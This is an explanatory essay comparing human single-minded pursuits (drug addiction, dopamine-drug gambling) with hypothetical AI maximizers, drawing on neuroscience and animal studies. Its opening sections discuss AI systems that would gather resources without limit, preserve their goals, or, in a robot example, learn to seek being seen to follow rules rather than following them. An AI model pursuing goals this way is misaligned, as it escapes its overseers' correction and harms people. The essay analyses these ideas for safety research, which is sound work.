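# When people pursue a single goal above all else: addiction, obsession, zealotry and extreme ambition, compared with AI systems

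## What it would mean for a person to be a maximizer

A maximizer is an agent that always picks the action it expects to yield the most of what it values, whatever that is. Economists use the idea as a simplified model of how people choose, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to reason about what very capable machines might do. In the extreme version, the agent values one narrow thing and gives up everything else for it. Most people instead want many things, such as food, company, sleep, money and the good opinion of their neighbours, and trade them off against one another. A few people come closer to the extreme version, and their lives provide evidence about how such an agent comes to exist and what stops it.

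The extreme version matters because a well-known argument about AI risk depends on it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) described artificial agents whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. He argued that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal, so a more intelligent machine would not give up making paperclips for something more sensible. Such an agent would also have reason to gather resources without limit, because almost any resource can serve almost any goal.

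Critics answer that people, the most capable agents anyone has observed, do not behave this way. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, describes humans as "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior" and doubts that greater intelligence brings greater consistency. To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 entities (organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine-learning models). Five then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed set of goals could explain each entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, organizations and models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein presents this as a pilot study. The raters were few, had similar training and disagreed widely about coherence. He also concedes that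 a clever creature may only look inconsistent because observers understand fewer of its actions.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2026) measured the errors that AI systems make rather than relying on opinions. The AI company Anthropic framed the question on its research blog as whether AI failures look like steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like human inconsistency. The paper defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance (scatter from one attempt to the next) rather than bias (error in the same direction every time). *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a model that hardly errs can still score as very incoherent, while a rock scores as perfectly coherent. The objection has force because scatter in a model's errors is weak evidence of whether the model pursues a goal.

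Neither study looks closely at people who do put one goal above the rest, though these exceptions bear directly on the dispute. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless by default. In his *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a fictional optimist raises the critics' objection that roughly 100% of the minds anyone has met, human or artificial, are not ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes accepts that his side needs to explain this. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he hypothesizes that human brains have an inborn reward for feeling that other people approve, which operates even when nobody is watching, and that sociopaths may partly lack it. If something does hold ordinary people back from pursuing a single goal above all else, studying the people in whom it fails could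 help show what it is.

Bostrom points out that all human minds form a small, tight cluster among the minds that could exist, so finding no human maximizers would tell us little about machines. If we did find people who were nearly maximizers, we would learn at least that a brain with ordinary human wants can come close to being one, and under what conditions.

### Consistent choice and single-minded choice

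People in this debate often confuse consistency with single-minded pursuit. A consistent agent ranks outcomes and always acts on the ranking. A single-minded person puts one goal ahead of their other goals in nearly every conflict. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022; x-risk is short for existential risk) defines utility maximization as always doing whatever scores highest on some utility function, given the agent's beliefs. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent values more. The definition does not limit how many things the agent may value.

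For example, Ana and Ben each have 100 free hours to divide between playing the piano (x hours) and seeing friends (y hours), so x + y = 100.

Ana's value is 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y. The logarithm, ln, rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so each extra hour on either activity adds less than the hour before it. One more hour at the piano adds about 0.6/x, and one more hour with friends adds about 0.4/y. If Ana split her time evenly, an extra piano hour would add 0.012 and an extra hour with friends 0.008, so she would do better to shift time to the piano. She gains from shifting until the two are equal:

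0.6/x = 0.4/y, with y = 100 − x, which gives x = 60 and y = 40.

Ben's value is x + 0.1y, where x is his hours at the piano and y is his hours with friends. Each hour adds the same amount however many he has already spent on either. Spending 60 hours at the piano and 40 with friends would give him 64. Every hour he moves to the piano adds 0.9, so he spends all 100 hours there and gets 100.

Ana and Ben are both perfect maximizers, but only Ben is single-minded. He values time with his friends, but he always chooses the piano because it never becomes less rewarding to him. His devotion is less secure than it looks, because if the value of an hour with friends rose to 1.1, more than an hour at the piano, he would abandon the piano completely. If Ana's weights changed, she would only shift some of her hours from one activity to another.

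Ana can also come to behave almost like Ben. If her weights are 0.99 and 0.01, she will spend 99 hours at the piano and one with friends, even though her pleasure in the piano still fades as it did before. She is nearly single-minded because time with friends has lost almost all its value to her. An observer who saw only their timetables could not easily tell her from Ben, but the remedy would be different. Ben would have to start tiring of the piano, while Ana would have to find friends worth seeing again. Both patterns occur in the human cases.

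Consistency is an even weaker condition than the example suggests. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Some behaviour is plainly not directed at a goal, so an agent can maximize a utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this logic but argues that it misses an important link between consistency and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates Shah's starting point with a creature that twitches on the ground. If a utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation, the creature maximizes it perfectly. Everyone therefore counts as a maximizer until someone specifies what the agent values.

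There is some pressure toward consistency. A person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with, slightly poorer. A trader could repeat this until the person's money ran out. Bostrom discusses the same kind of trap for people whose beliefs break the rules of probability, and observes that those who don't expect to meet such a trader lose little by staying inconsistent. Grace adds that trying to become consistent can fail, because changing one preference to remove a contradiction may create another just as bad. Where the pressure works, it pushes people toward being like Ana as much as toward being like Ben.

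No physical agent could be a perfect maximizer, since working out the best action in every situation takes more computation than anything has. Grace instead proposes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, moves on to one that also controls the windows, and much further along reaches a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to hold one room at 68 degrees. She places people not very far along it, though far enough to be alarming. The useful question is then how close a person comes to being a maximizer. "Near-maximizer" can stand for a person or system whose behaviour does well on most of the five tests set out below, with one narrow goal replacing value.

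### Instrumental goals and reinforcement learning

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to get something else, as money does. Bostrom lists five instrumental goals that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent can have these goals without any feeling. Bostrom notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say the typical person has a "drive" to fill one out. In people, instrumental goals can be clues to the pursuit of a single end, because someone who lies, saves, recruits or seeks office for its sake is planning for it. But from outside, it can be hard to tell whether someone wants power for a purpose or for itself.

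In reinforcement learning, a learner tries something, receives a reward signal that measures how well it went, and becomes slightly more likely to repeat actions that preceded a good signal. Engineers write the signal into software, while in animals and people the brain supplies it. Byrnes describes the human version as a built-in list of dozens of items, which includes pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. The learner may end up wanting something other than what the designer had in mind. Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. He predicts that the robot would come to want to be noticed following the rules, rather than to follow them.

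### The ordinary baseline and the five tests

In ordinary life, several things keep any one goal from taking over. People's desires fade as they act on them. A meal ends hunger, and a tired pianist stops enjoying the piano. People also switch between goals, moving from work to dinner to sleep, and often pursue in the evening a goal they put off in the morning. They give up goals that become too harmful or dangerous, as when someone leaves a career that is wrecking a marriage or abandons a climb when the weather turns. Over longer periods, the goals themselves change. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child without much liking children, expecting to come to love their own. Most people do all this without unusual self-control, and those who don't do it stand out.

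The five tests ask how far someone has departed from it.

| Test | What counts as passing |
|---|---|
| Does the goal win against other goals? | The person gives up food, safety, money, family or work for the goal nearly every time they conflict. |
| Does the wish for it never fill up? | Getting more of the goal does not reduce the effort the person puts into getting still more. |
| Does the agent plan far ahead for it? | The person takes costly steps now that can pay off only months or years later. |
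| Does it accept any means? | The person uses whatever method works best, including lying, crime or violence, and holds back only when the method would damage the goal. |
| Does the pursuit survive a change of circumstances? | The person carries on in a new place, among new people, or after the original reason for starting has gone. |

Whether an agent stops after reaching a goal depends on what it would give up by continuing, as well as on the goal itself. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it might count them again and again, gathering more resources for more checks, because each check makes success very slightly more certain and the machine gives up nothing it cares about. A person with 32 paperclips would get bored and move on to something else. A modest goal therefore doesn't guarantee modest behaviour in an agent that has no other goals.

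Byrnes argues that when people save for a car or study for years to become doctors, pride and the approval of friends usually reward them at each step, so they may be responding to immediate rewards rather than a distant goal. If he is right, a plan that someone keeps to while everyone around them disapproves is stronger evidence that they are pursuing a distant goal.

Whether a person who rejects some means of reaching a goal can still be a maximizer depends on the reason. A thief who skips a house because the owner is home can still be one, since being caught would hurt his goal, but not if he skips it because the owner is poor, since he then cares about something besides that goal.

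### How the cases were chosen

In an essay on addiction and AI, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner treated drug addicts as approximate single-minded optimizers. Mir-Montazeri had met such patients as a doctor on a psychiatric ward. They warned that the comparison could mislead, because addicts are still human and machines may share none of our assumptions. Considering obsession, zealotry and extreme ambition as well reduces the risk of mistaking a peculiarity of addiction for a general rule.

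Seven cases cover that range: heroin and cocaine addiction, compulsive gambling in patients who take dopamine drugs, anorexia nervosa, Olympic champions and people with obsessive careers, militants ready to die for a cause, Stalin, and the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. In each case, people pursuing one goal gave up or seriously risked things that most others protect. The goals came from very different sources, including a drug, a prescription, a group of comrades and a theory about how to do the most good, so any conditions that recur across the seven are unlikely to be specific to one illness or one person's life.

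The famous cases are a biased sample. Stalin is famous because he won. Others may have wanted power as badly but lost early, and few people write long biographies of them. Similarly, swimmers who train as hard as the champion but finish ninth rarely publish memoirs. The bias runs the other way for Bankman-Fried, who drew scrutiny because his company collapsed. A founder with the same appetite for risk whose bets succeeded might now be considered a prudent manager. Biographers also know how the story ends, and they can make a life look more single-minded than it was from day to day. Famous cases can show that a person is capable of behaving this way, but they are poor evidence of how common such people are or how often single-mindedness succeeds. The medical cases are better evidence because researchers have studied patients in groups, though patients who reach a clinic may be more severely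 ill than those who never go.

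## Heroin and cocaine addiction

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner build their comparison on patients like Dave, a composite of several real people. He began taking drugs, mostly heroin, at 14 after his parents divorced, and became homeless after fights with his family about the drugs. He repeatedly came home in tears, asked to sleep on the couch, and disappeared a few days later with the money and anything valuable he could carry. They argue that people like Dave resemble a single-minded optimizer more closely as the addiction advances, because they take more and more of the drug and use up money and friendships to get it.

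They find three of Bostrom's five instrumental goals in addicts: acquiring resources, improving technology and keeping the same final goals. They attribute the last to drug culture, which sets itself apart from the rest of society and so makes it harder to stop, though they concede that individual addicts probably don't join it for that purpose. The two missing goals are becoming more intelligent and staying alive. The lack of the goal of staying alive is a problem for the comparison, because addicts have to stay alive to keep taking heroin.

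Dave also lies to get shelter and money. People will help him only if they believe he wants to quit, so he pretends that he does until he gets what he came for. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner note that addicts seem to lie only when they stand to gain by it, as one would expect if lying is a means to an end. They acknowledge that addicts are somewhat short-sighted and that heavy use damages their thinking, which limits the harm they can do. They also doubt that addicts count as rational agents, so they claim only that addicts try to get as much of the drug as possible, however badly.

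Patients on a psychiatric ward are probably among the worst cases, and their theft and lying don't show whether any alternative could lead them to give up the drug. Dave may be like Ben, for whom the piano never becomes less rewarding, or like the version of Ana for whom friends have lost nearly all their value. Under one theory of addiction, Dave is an extreme case of Ben.

### Redish's model: a reward that never stops teaching

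The theory starts from how dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, responds to ordinary rewards. According to *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addiction, dopamine cells in monkeys at first fire when fruit juice arrives. Once the monkey has learned that a picture comes before the juice, the cells fire at the picture instead of the juice. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* adds that firing drops below its usual level if the juice then fails to come. Many researchers conclude that the cells signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which they call the prediction error. When the prediction is right, the error is zero and learning stops.

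In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs break this stopping rule. Cocaine and heroin raise dopamine through their chemistry, whether or not the user expected them. He wrote the error as

error = max(γ^d × (R + V(next)) − V(now) + D, D).

V(now) is the value the learner predicts for its current situation, such as seeing a pipe. R is the ordinary reward that follows, and V(next) is the predicted value of the next situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive after a delay d. D is the extra dopamine that the drug produces directly, and max sets the error to the larger of the two quantities. After each experience, the learner adds a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate, to V(now).

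Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the reward follows at once and nothing comes after it. For food, with R = 1 and D = 0, the error is 1 − V. The first meal raises V from 0 to 0.1, the second raises it by 0.09, and V gradually levels off at 1. A drug that is just as pleasant as food also has R = 1, but it has D = 1, so the error is 2 − V or 1, whichever is larger. The first dose raises V by 0.2. After the seventh dose V is above 1, so the error stays at its minimum of 1. Every later dose then adds exactly 0.1, and V grows without limit.

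| Experiences so far | Predicted value of food | Predicted value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.34 |
| 1,300 | 1.00 | 130.34 |

Because of the floor, the drug eventually overtakes every alternative. One five times as good as food loses to the drug after the 47th dose, and a better one loses later. Without the floor, the error would be R − V + D, the drug's value would settle at 2, and the drug would behave like a food twice as good as ordinary food.

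An animal that already knows that one signal predicts a reward learns little about a second signal added beside it, because the reward is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. In the model, cocaine always produces an error of at least D, so it should teach the animal about the second signal anyway. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*. One group of rats learned to associate a stimulus with cocaine, then received cocaine together with that stimulus and a new one. A comparison group received the two stimuli together without the earlier training. The first group learned much less about the new stimulus, so blocking occurred, contrary to the model's prediction.

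Other evidence fits Redish's model better. *Disordered gambling* reports that dopamine recordings from animals taking cocaine show a response both to the signal and to the drug itself, as Redish expected, though tests in humans have given equivocal results. It is implausible that a drug signal's value could grow without limit in a real brain, because neurons can fire only so fast. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, a 2025 study, describes a milder version of the hypothesis in which the response to drug signals rises toward a maximum. In 2008, Redish, Jensen and Johnson treated runaway value as one of ten ways decision-making could go wrong in addiction. The model also implies that only drugs can be addictive, which fits poorly with compulsive gambling, including in some patients taking dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease.

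### Animals with something else to choose

If a drug's value kept growing with use, animals with long drug histories should choose it over nearly anything else. For decades few researchers tested this, because most experiments gave animals no alternative to the drug. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats two levers. One delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats sampled both levers twice, then made eight choices between them. Overall, 94% of the rats preferred the saccharin. In the main group of 43, the preference was already clear on the second day.

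The experimenters then tried to reverse the preference for saccharin. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, while cocaine takes about six seconds to act. They also required eight presses for either reward instead of two. The rats kept choosing saccharin. The experimenters also gave 11 rats six hours of access to cocaine a day for three weeks, and their intake rose from about 7 mg to 26 mg a day. Such escalation is a hallmark of addiction. When offered the choice, these rats also shifted to saccharin, and none preferred cocaine after ten days.

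How hard rats work for cocaine on a single lever is a misleading measure of how much they value it, as Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) found in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*. When each reward required more presses than the last, rats worked about twice as far up the scale for cocaine as for sweet water, yet the same rats preferred sweet water when they had to choose. The extra effort came from cocaine's stimulant effect, and it disappeared when the experimenters imposed a ten-minute wait after each reward to let the stimulation wear off. The experimenters then measured the strength of the preference by increasing the presses required for sweet water alone. The rats became indifferent when sweet water required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. They valued the weakest concentration of sweet water tested about the same as cocaine.

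One group in that study had taken about 1,300 doses of cocaine over six months and still chose it only about 10% of the time. In the worked example, the drug is 130 times as valuable as food after 1,300 doses. This result doesn't refute Redish's model outright, because the size of D is a free choice and a much smaller D would delay the point at which the drug overtakes food. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the drug's value steadily grows relative to other rewards.

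A minority of rats did behave as he would expect. Among the rats with the heaviest past use, fewer than 15% kept taking cocaine even when they were hungry and could have sugar instead. Cantin and colleagues compare these rats to the minority of human cocaine users who become addicted, and suggest that the other rats are resilient.

In these experiments, a count of choices can overstate how much the rats still wanted saccharin, because some of their choices were habits. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025) reports that rats trained to choose between saccharin and cocaine kept choosing saccharin after they had drunk their fill of it, or after experimenters had paired it with a substance that made them ill. Habit doesn't explain how the preference formed so quickly, however.

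The most alarming result comes from an experiment described in *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* (Banks and Negus, 2012), in which rhesus monkeys chose between cocaine injections and food, with no other food available. Over eight days they chose cocaine almost exclusively and lost 6 to 10% of their body weight. Judged by the first of the five tests, these animals were close to maximizers, at least for a week. Cocaine also suppresses appetite, which may have made food less attractive, and in other experiments larger food rewards drew monkeys away from cocaine. In Banks and Negus's own work, letting monkeys take more than ten times as much cocaine each day did not change their choices between cocaine and food. Monkeys dependent on opioids such as heroin, by contrast, chose the drug much more often in withdrawal. Methadone, a long-acting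 opioid that doctors prescribe to heroin users, prevented the increase.

In a 1980 experiment that Kearns reviews, baboons could choose between heroin and food throughout the day. When they could choose every two minutes, they took about 80 of each. As the experimenters lengthened the wait to 12 minutes, leaving far fewer choices, the baboons cut heroin sharply and food only a little. They treated heroin the way people on a reduced income treat restaurant meals, whereas Ben would have spent every remaining choice on heroin.

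Rats' choices also depend on how many presses each reward requires. Kearns describes rats that took heroin on about 30% of trials when heroin and saccharin each required one press, and on about 70% when saccharin required 32 and heroin still required one. In a preprint by Nowak, Estes and colleagues (2025), *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, the number of presses required for sucrose rose from one to 50 within each session, while cocaine always required three. The rats took sucrose early and cocaine late. After a day without food, or when loud noise accompanied each dose of cocaine, male rats shifted toward sucrose but females did not. The reason for this difference is unclear, but it shows that an average across animals can hide some whose choices do not respond to consequences.

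Company can also compete with drugs. In experiments by Venniro and colleagues, rats gave up heroin and methamphetamine, a stimulant, when they could choose a short meeting with another rat instead. Kearns points out that those rats had only about 15 choices a day, so each drug infusion meant giving up a meeting, and that with more choices they might have taken both. Alcohol produced the opposite result. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (2022), Augier, Schwabl and colleagues found that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. Two weeks of isolation made other rats work harder for company, yet they still chose alcohol more than 96% of the time. They kept choosing it until it took 10 to 16 times as much effort as company. In the same laboratory's earlier work, only about 15% of rats of this breed had chosen alcohol over saccharin.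 Whether rats prefer a drug therefore depends heavily on the alternative.

### Soldiers, volunteers and payment for staying clean

The largest test of how a change of circumstances affects addiction in people came from the Vietnam War. In 1971 the US government asked the sociologist Lee Robins to study what became of soldiers who had used heroin there. She drew her sample from Army enlisted men who left Vietnam in September of that year, and deliberately included many whose urine had tested positive for drugs at departure. Her team interviewed about 900 men 8 to 12 months after their return and followed up after three years. Almost half of enlisted men had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about a fifth had been addicted. Of those who had been addicted, about 5% became addicted again within the first year and 12% within three years.

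About half of the men addicted in Vietnam took heroin again at home, but most of those who did were not addicted again. In Vietnam, heroin was cheap, easy to get and pure enough to smoke, and the men were young, bored, frightened and far from their families. At home it was expensive and illegal, users generally injected it, and the men had jobs and relatives. The result applies less well to someone like Dave, who became addicted in the same place and among the same people he would have to live with afterwards. Soldiers are also unusual because many would never have tried heroin without the war. Still, about a fifth of an army had been physically dependent on one of the most addictive drugs known, and for most of them the dependence ended with their tour of duty.

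Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, had regular users of crack cocaine choose between the drug and money. The participants, who were not seeking treatment, lived on a hospital ward for several weeks. On test days they smoked a sample dose, then chose repeatedly between another dose of the same size and $5, in cash or as a voucher for goods, which they would receive only when they left the ward. They usually chose the drug when the dose was large and often chose the money when the dose was small. In a later experiment, methamphetamine users chose the $5 about half the time. By Hart's account, everyone chose the money when he offered $20.

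Money is a flawed alternative to drugs in these experiments because it can buy drugs. A crack user who turns down a small dose now for $20 next week may be planning to smoke more next week. The human studies in Kearns's review suggest that this concern is justified. When experimenters told heroin-dependent volunteers that they could have a free opioid after the session, the volunteers chose the opioid less often during the session and took more money. Hart's vouchers for goods only partly solve this problem, since people can sell the goods.

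Contingency management is a treatment that pays people only while they stay off a drug. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 cocaine-dependent adults the same counselling, and half of them also earned vouchers for each urine sample free of cocaine. Each clean sample in a row earned more than the one before, and a positive sample reset the amount to its starting value. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. The voucher group's longest unbroken stretch without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0 weeks.

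Kenneth Silverman and colleagues (1996) ran a stricter test with people on methadone who also used cocaine. The comparison group received vouchers regardless of their urine results, so any difference had to come from making the vouchers conditional on abstinence. Nearly half of those paid for abstinence stayed off cocaine for between 7 and 12 weeks, while only one person in the comparison group managed more than two weeks. Such effects tend to shrink after the payments stop. US regulators have not approved any medication for stimulant addiction, as Nowak and colleagues note, so there are few alternative treatments.

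Most people who become addicted eventually stop meeting the criteria, according to surveys. Using interviews with a large sample of American adults, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated that 99% of people ever dependent on cocaine would eventually stop being dependent, half of them within about five years. For alcohol the figures were 91% and 14 years. Household surveys miss people who are homeless, in prison or dead, and people who no longer meet the criteria may not be abstinent. Clinic samples have the opposite bias because they leave out people who recover without treatment. This helps explain why Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner report that most patients relapse within ten years of successful treatment.

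The outlook is far worse for long-term heroin users than for most cocaine users. Yih-Ing Hser and colleagues (2001) traced 581 men whom California courts had sent for compulsory treatment in the early 1960s. After 33 years, 284 had died.

### Disease or disorder of choice

Scientists disagree about what this evidence shows about the addicted person's will. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* calls addiction a chronic, recurrent brain disease, and the neuroscientists George Koob and Nora Volkow are the best-known defenders of that view. They define addiction by three things: a compulsion to seek and take the drug, loss of control over the amount, and a miserable emotional state without it. Repeated use involves brain regions beyond the dopamine system, links drug cues to craving, and makes the reward system less sensitive to ordinary pleasures. A single dose, a familiar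 street or a bad day can then bring back the old pattern of drug use years later, as Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner also describe.

The psychologist Gene Heyman argues in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that addicts' drug use is voluntary, by which he means that its consequences can change it. Addicts who quit commonly give reasons such as money, children, health or the respect of others. Vouchers from a clinic can help addicts stop using drugs, but they can't cure Alzheimer's disease. Heyman accepts that drugs change the brain, but because all learning does too, a brain change alone can't show that an action is beyond control.

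He explains self-destructive use by how people weigh their options. Suppose a day with the drug is always worth 2 points more than a day without it, but each day of use lowers the value of the next ten days by 0.6. A person who has abstained for a long time gets 10 points a day without the drug and would get 12 on the first day with it. After ten straight days of use, a day with the drug is worth only 12 − 6 = 6 points. A day without it would be worth 4, so using is still the better choice for that day. Someone who always takes the better option today ends up with 6 points a day instead of 10. Skipping one day loses 2 points that day but adds 0.6 to each of the next ten, so a person who considered at least the next four days would skip it.

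Defenders of the disease view reply that control comes in degrees. A person who refuses a small dose for $20 on a quiet ward may be unable to refuse one when in withdrawal at home. They add that people who recover without help may have had milder cases. In controlled experiments, addicts also seek the drug in ways that contradict the value they say it has for them, as Keramati and Gutkin (2012) note in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*. They model the brain as making decisions at several levels, where the drug biases the lower, habitual levels while the higher levels assign it a low value. However, human studies have not convincingly confirmed the broader claim that habit takes over from deliberate choice, as Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021) observe in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*.

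The two sides disagree more about what would count as compulsion than about the facts. Banks and Negus treat addiction as a disorder of choice and still study its pharmacology. In their view, five of the seven criteria in the diagnostic manual of the time describe how a person divides their effort between the drug and everything else. On either account the addict is a poor example of a maximizer. If the disease view is right, many addicts are acting on an urge they would rather be rid of, not pursuing a goal they want to have, while if Heyman is right, they are choosing what they value but looking too short a time ahead to get much of it.

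### Addiction and the five tests

Addicts often choose drugs over other goals in daily life, and the monkeys that lost weight show how far this can go. But people and animals also choose sweet water, company, $20 or vouchers over drugs, so the preference for drugs depends on how weak the alternatives are. Most addicts therefore resemble Ana more than Ben. Treatment can work by offering them something else they value, even if the drug remains as pleasant as ever.

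A dose of heroin satisfies the craving for a few hours. The craving returns as the drug wears off, and over months tolerance raises the amount needed. Hunger also returns every day, but a healthy person's meals don't keep getting bigger. Animal experiments are a poor guide to whether a dose satisfies. Banks and Negus report that animals typically press a lever most for medium doses and less for smaller or larger ones, but a large dose can also impair movement, so an animal that presses less doesn't necessarily want the drug less.

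Addicts differ widely in what they will do to get drugs. Dave robbed the family that sheltered him. In a study of more than 1,000 people entering drug treatment in England in the 1990s, Michael Gossop and colleagues found that about half had committed no theft or other crime for gain in the previous three months, while about a tenth had committed three-quarters of the offences. It is unknown whether those who committed no such crimes held back out of conscience or fear, or because they could pay for their drugs, but a drug maximizer without money would have stolen.

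People keep pursuing a drug through some changes of circumstances but not others. Most of the soldiers stopped when they returned home. Other people return to the drug after years of abstinence when they meet an old friend or walk down a familiar street, so moving away from those reminders can matter as much as willpower.

Addicts fail most clearly at planning far ahead. Nancy Petry, Warren Bickel and Marvin Arnett (1998) asked heroin addicts and comparison volunteers to continue a story about a man who wakes up and begins to think about his future. The addicts' stories extended nine days into the future on average, compared with 4.7 years for the other volunteers' stories. Gregory Madden and colleagues (1997) gave people imaginary choices between a smaller amount of money or opioids now and a larger amount later. Opioid-dependent patients gave up more money than other people did to avoid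 waiting, and gave up even more when the later reward was heroin. The impatience may precede the addiction as well as result from it, and withdrawal, which begins within a day of the last dose, would make anyone care more about tonight than next year. Hart's volunteers did wait weeks for their $20, so addicts can sometimes look further ahead.

A person who wanted as much heroin as possible over a lifetime would behave differently from Dave. They would stay healthy, keep a well-paid job, take breaks to lower their tolerance and avoid prison. They might even get a master's degree in organic chemistry, which Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner give as an example of the kind of self-improvement addicts don't seek. Dave didn't plan even a month ahead. Every time he emptied his family's house, he risked losing access to the couch he would need again.

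## Gambling caused by dopamine drugs

Because Dave started on drugs so young, it is hard to separate the effects of heroin on his later behaviour from those of his circumstances. A drug's effect is easier to isolate in people with Parkinson's disease who become compulsive gamblers. Most are in their fifties or older, with settled habits, and take a drug prescribed to help them move. Some then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call impulse control disorders. M. Leann Dodd and colleagues (2005) described 11 patients at the Mayo Clinic who became pathological gamblers while taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. In seven of them, the gambling started within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose.

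### How the drugs act

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine. The brain turns levodopa, the standard treatment, into dopamine, while dopamine agonists such as pramipexole and ropinirole activate the brain's dopamine receptors directly. The cells that supply the movement circuits die before those that supply the reward circuits, so a dose high enough to restore movement can overstimulate the reward circuits. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026), in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, consider this the likely mechanism, in combination with weaknesses that the disease causes in the networks for motivation and self-control, but they add that nobody fully understands it.

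The drugs may also weaken learning from losses. Dopamine normally dips after a disappointment, which teaches the brain to expect less next time. An agonist can mask this dip because it stimulates the receptors continuously. Michael Frank and colleagues (2004) had Parkinson's patients learn by trial and error which symbols were usually correct. Patients off their medication learned more from wrong answers, and patients on it learned more from right ones.

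Suppose a slot machine charges $1 a spin and pays $9 one time in ten, so a player loses 10 cents a spin on average. A learner who gives wins and losses equal weight will come to value a spin at minus 10 cents, which is correct. If a drug halves the effect of each disappointment, the estimated value V stops changing when

0.1 × (8 − V) = 0.5 × 0.9 × (V + 1), which gives V = 0.64.

This learner values each spin as if it gained 64 cents. The value levels off, whereas in Redish's model of addictive drugs it grows without limit. If a smaller dose restored disappointments to three-quarters of their normal effect, the value would fall to 16 cents, and the game would still seem worth playing. It would seem like a bad bet only once disappointments had regained about 89% of their normal effect. Real patients are more complicated, but the example shows how cutting the dose could change behaviour less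 than stopping the drug does.

### How close this comes to an experiment

A doctor gives a dopamine agonist to an adult whose character is already formed, and may later withdraw it. The patient's home, spouse and access to casinos stay the same. This would be a true experiment if patients received the drug at random, but doctors choose who gets it, and they tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to impulse control disorders anyway. The disease being treated could also cause the compulsions by itself.

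Two findings suggest that Parkinson's disease itself is not the cause. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2013) questioned 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients and 143 healthy people, and about a fifth of each group reported some symptoms of compulsive behaviour. Agonists seem to have the same effect in people without Parkinson's disease. Doctors prescribe them for prolactinoma, a tumour of the pituitary gland, and according to *Treatment of Prolactinoma*, studies have found impulse control disorders in 8 to 25% of those patients.

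In the largest study of patients already in treatment, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) interviewed 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease at specialist clinics in the United States and Canada. They selected patients at random from those with scheduled visits, and a drug manufacturer supported the work, as NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes. They found a current disorder in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 10 of every 17 affected agonist users owed their disorder to the drug. The rate was only 7.2% among patients taking levodopa alone, according to a review, *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson’s Disease*. When the team first presented the study at a conference, MDedge, a medical news service, reported separate figures for each behaviour:

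| Behaviour | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

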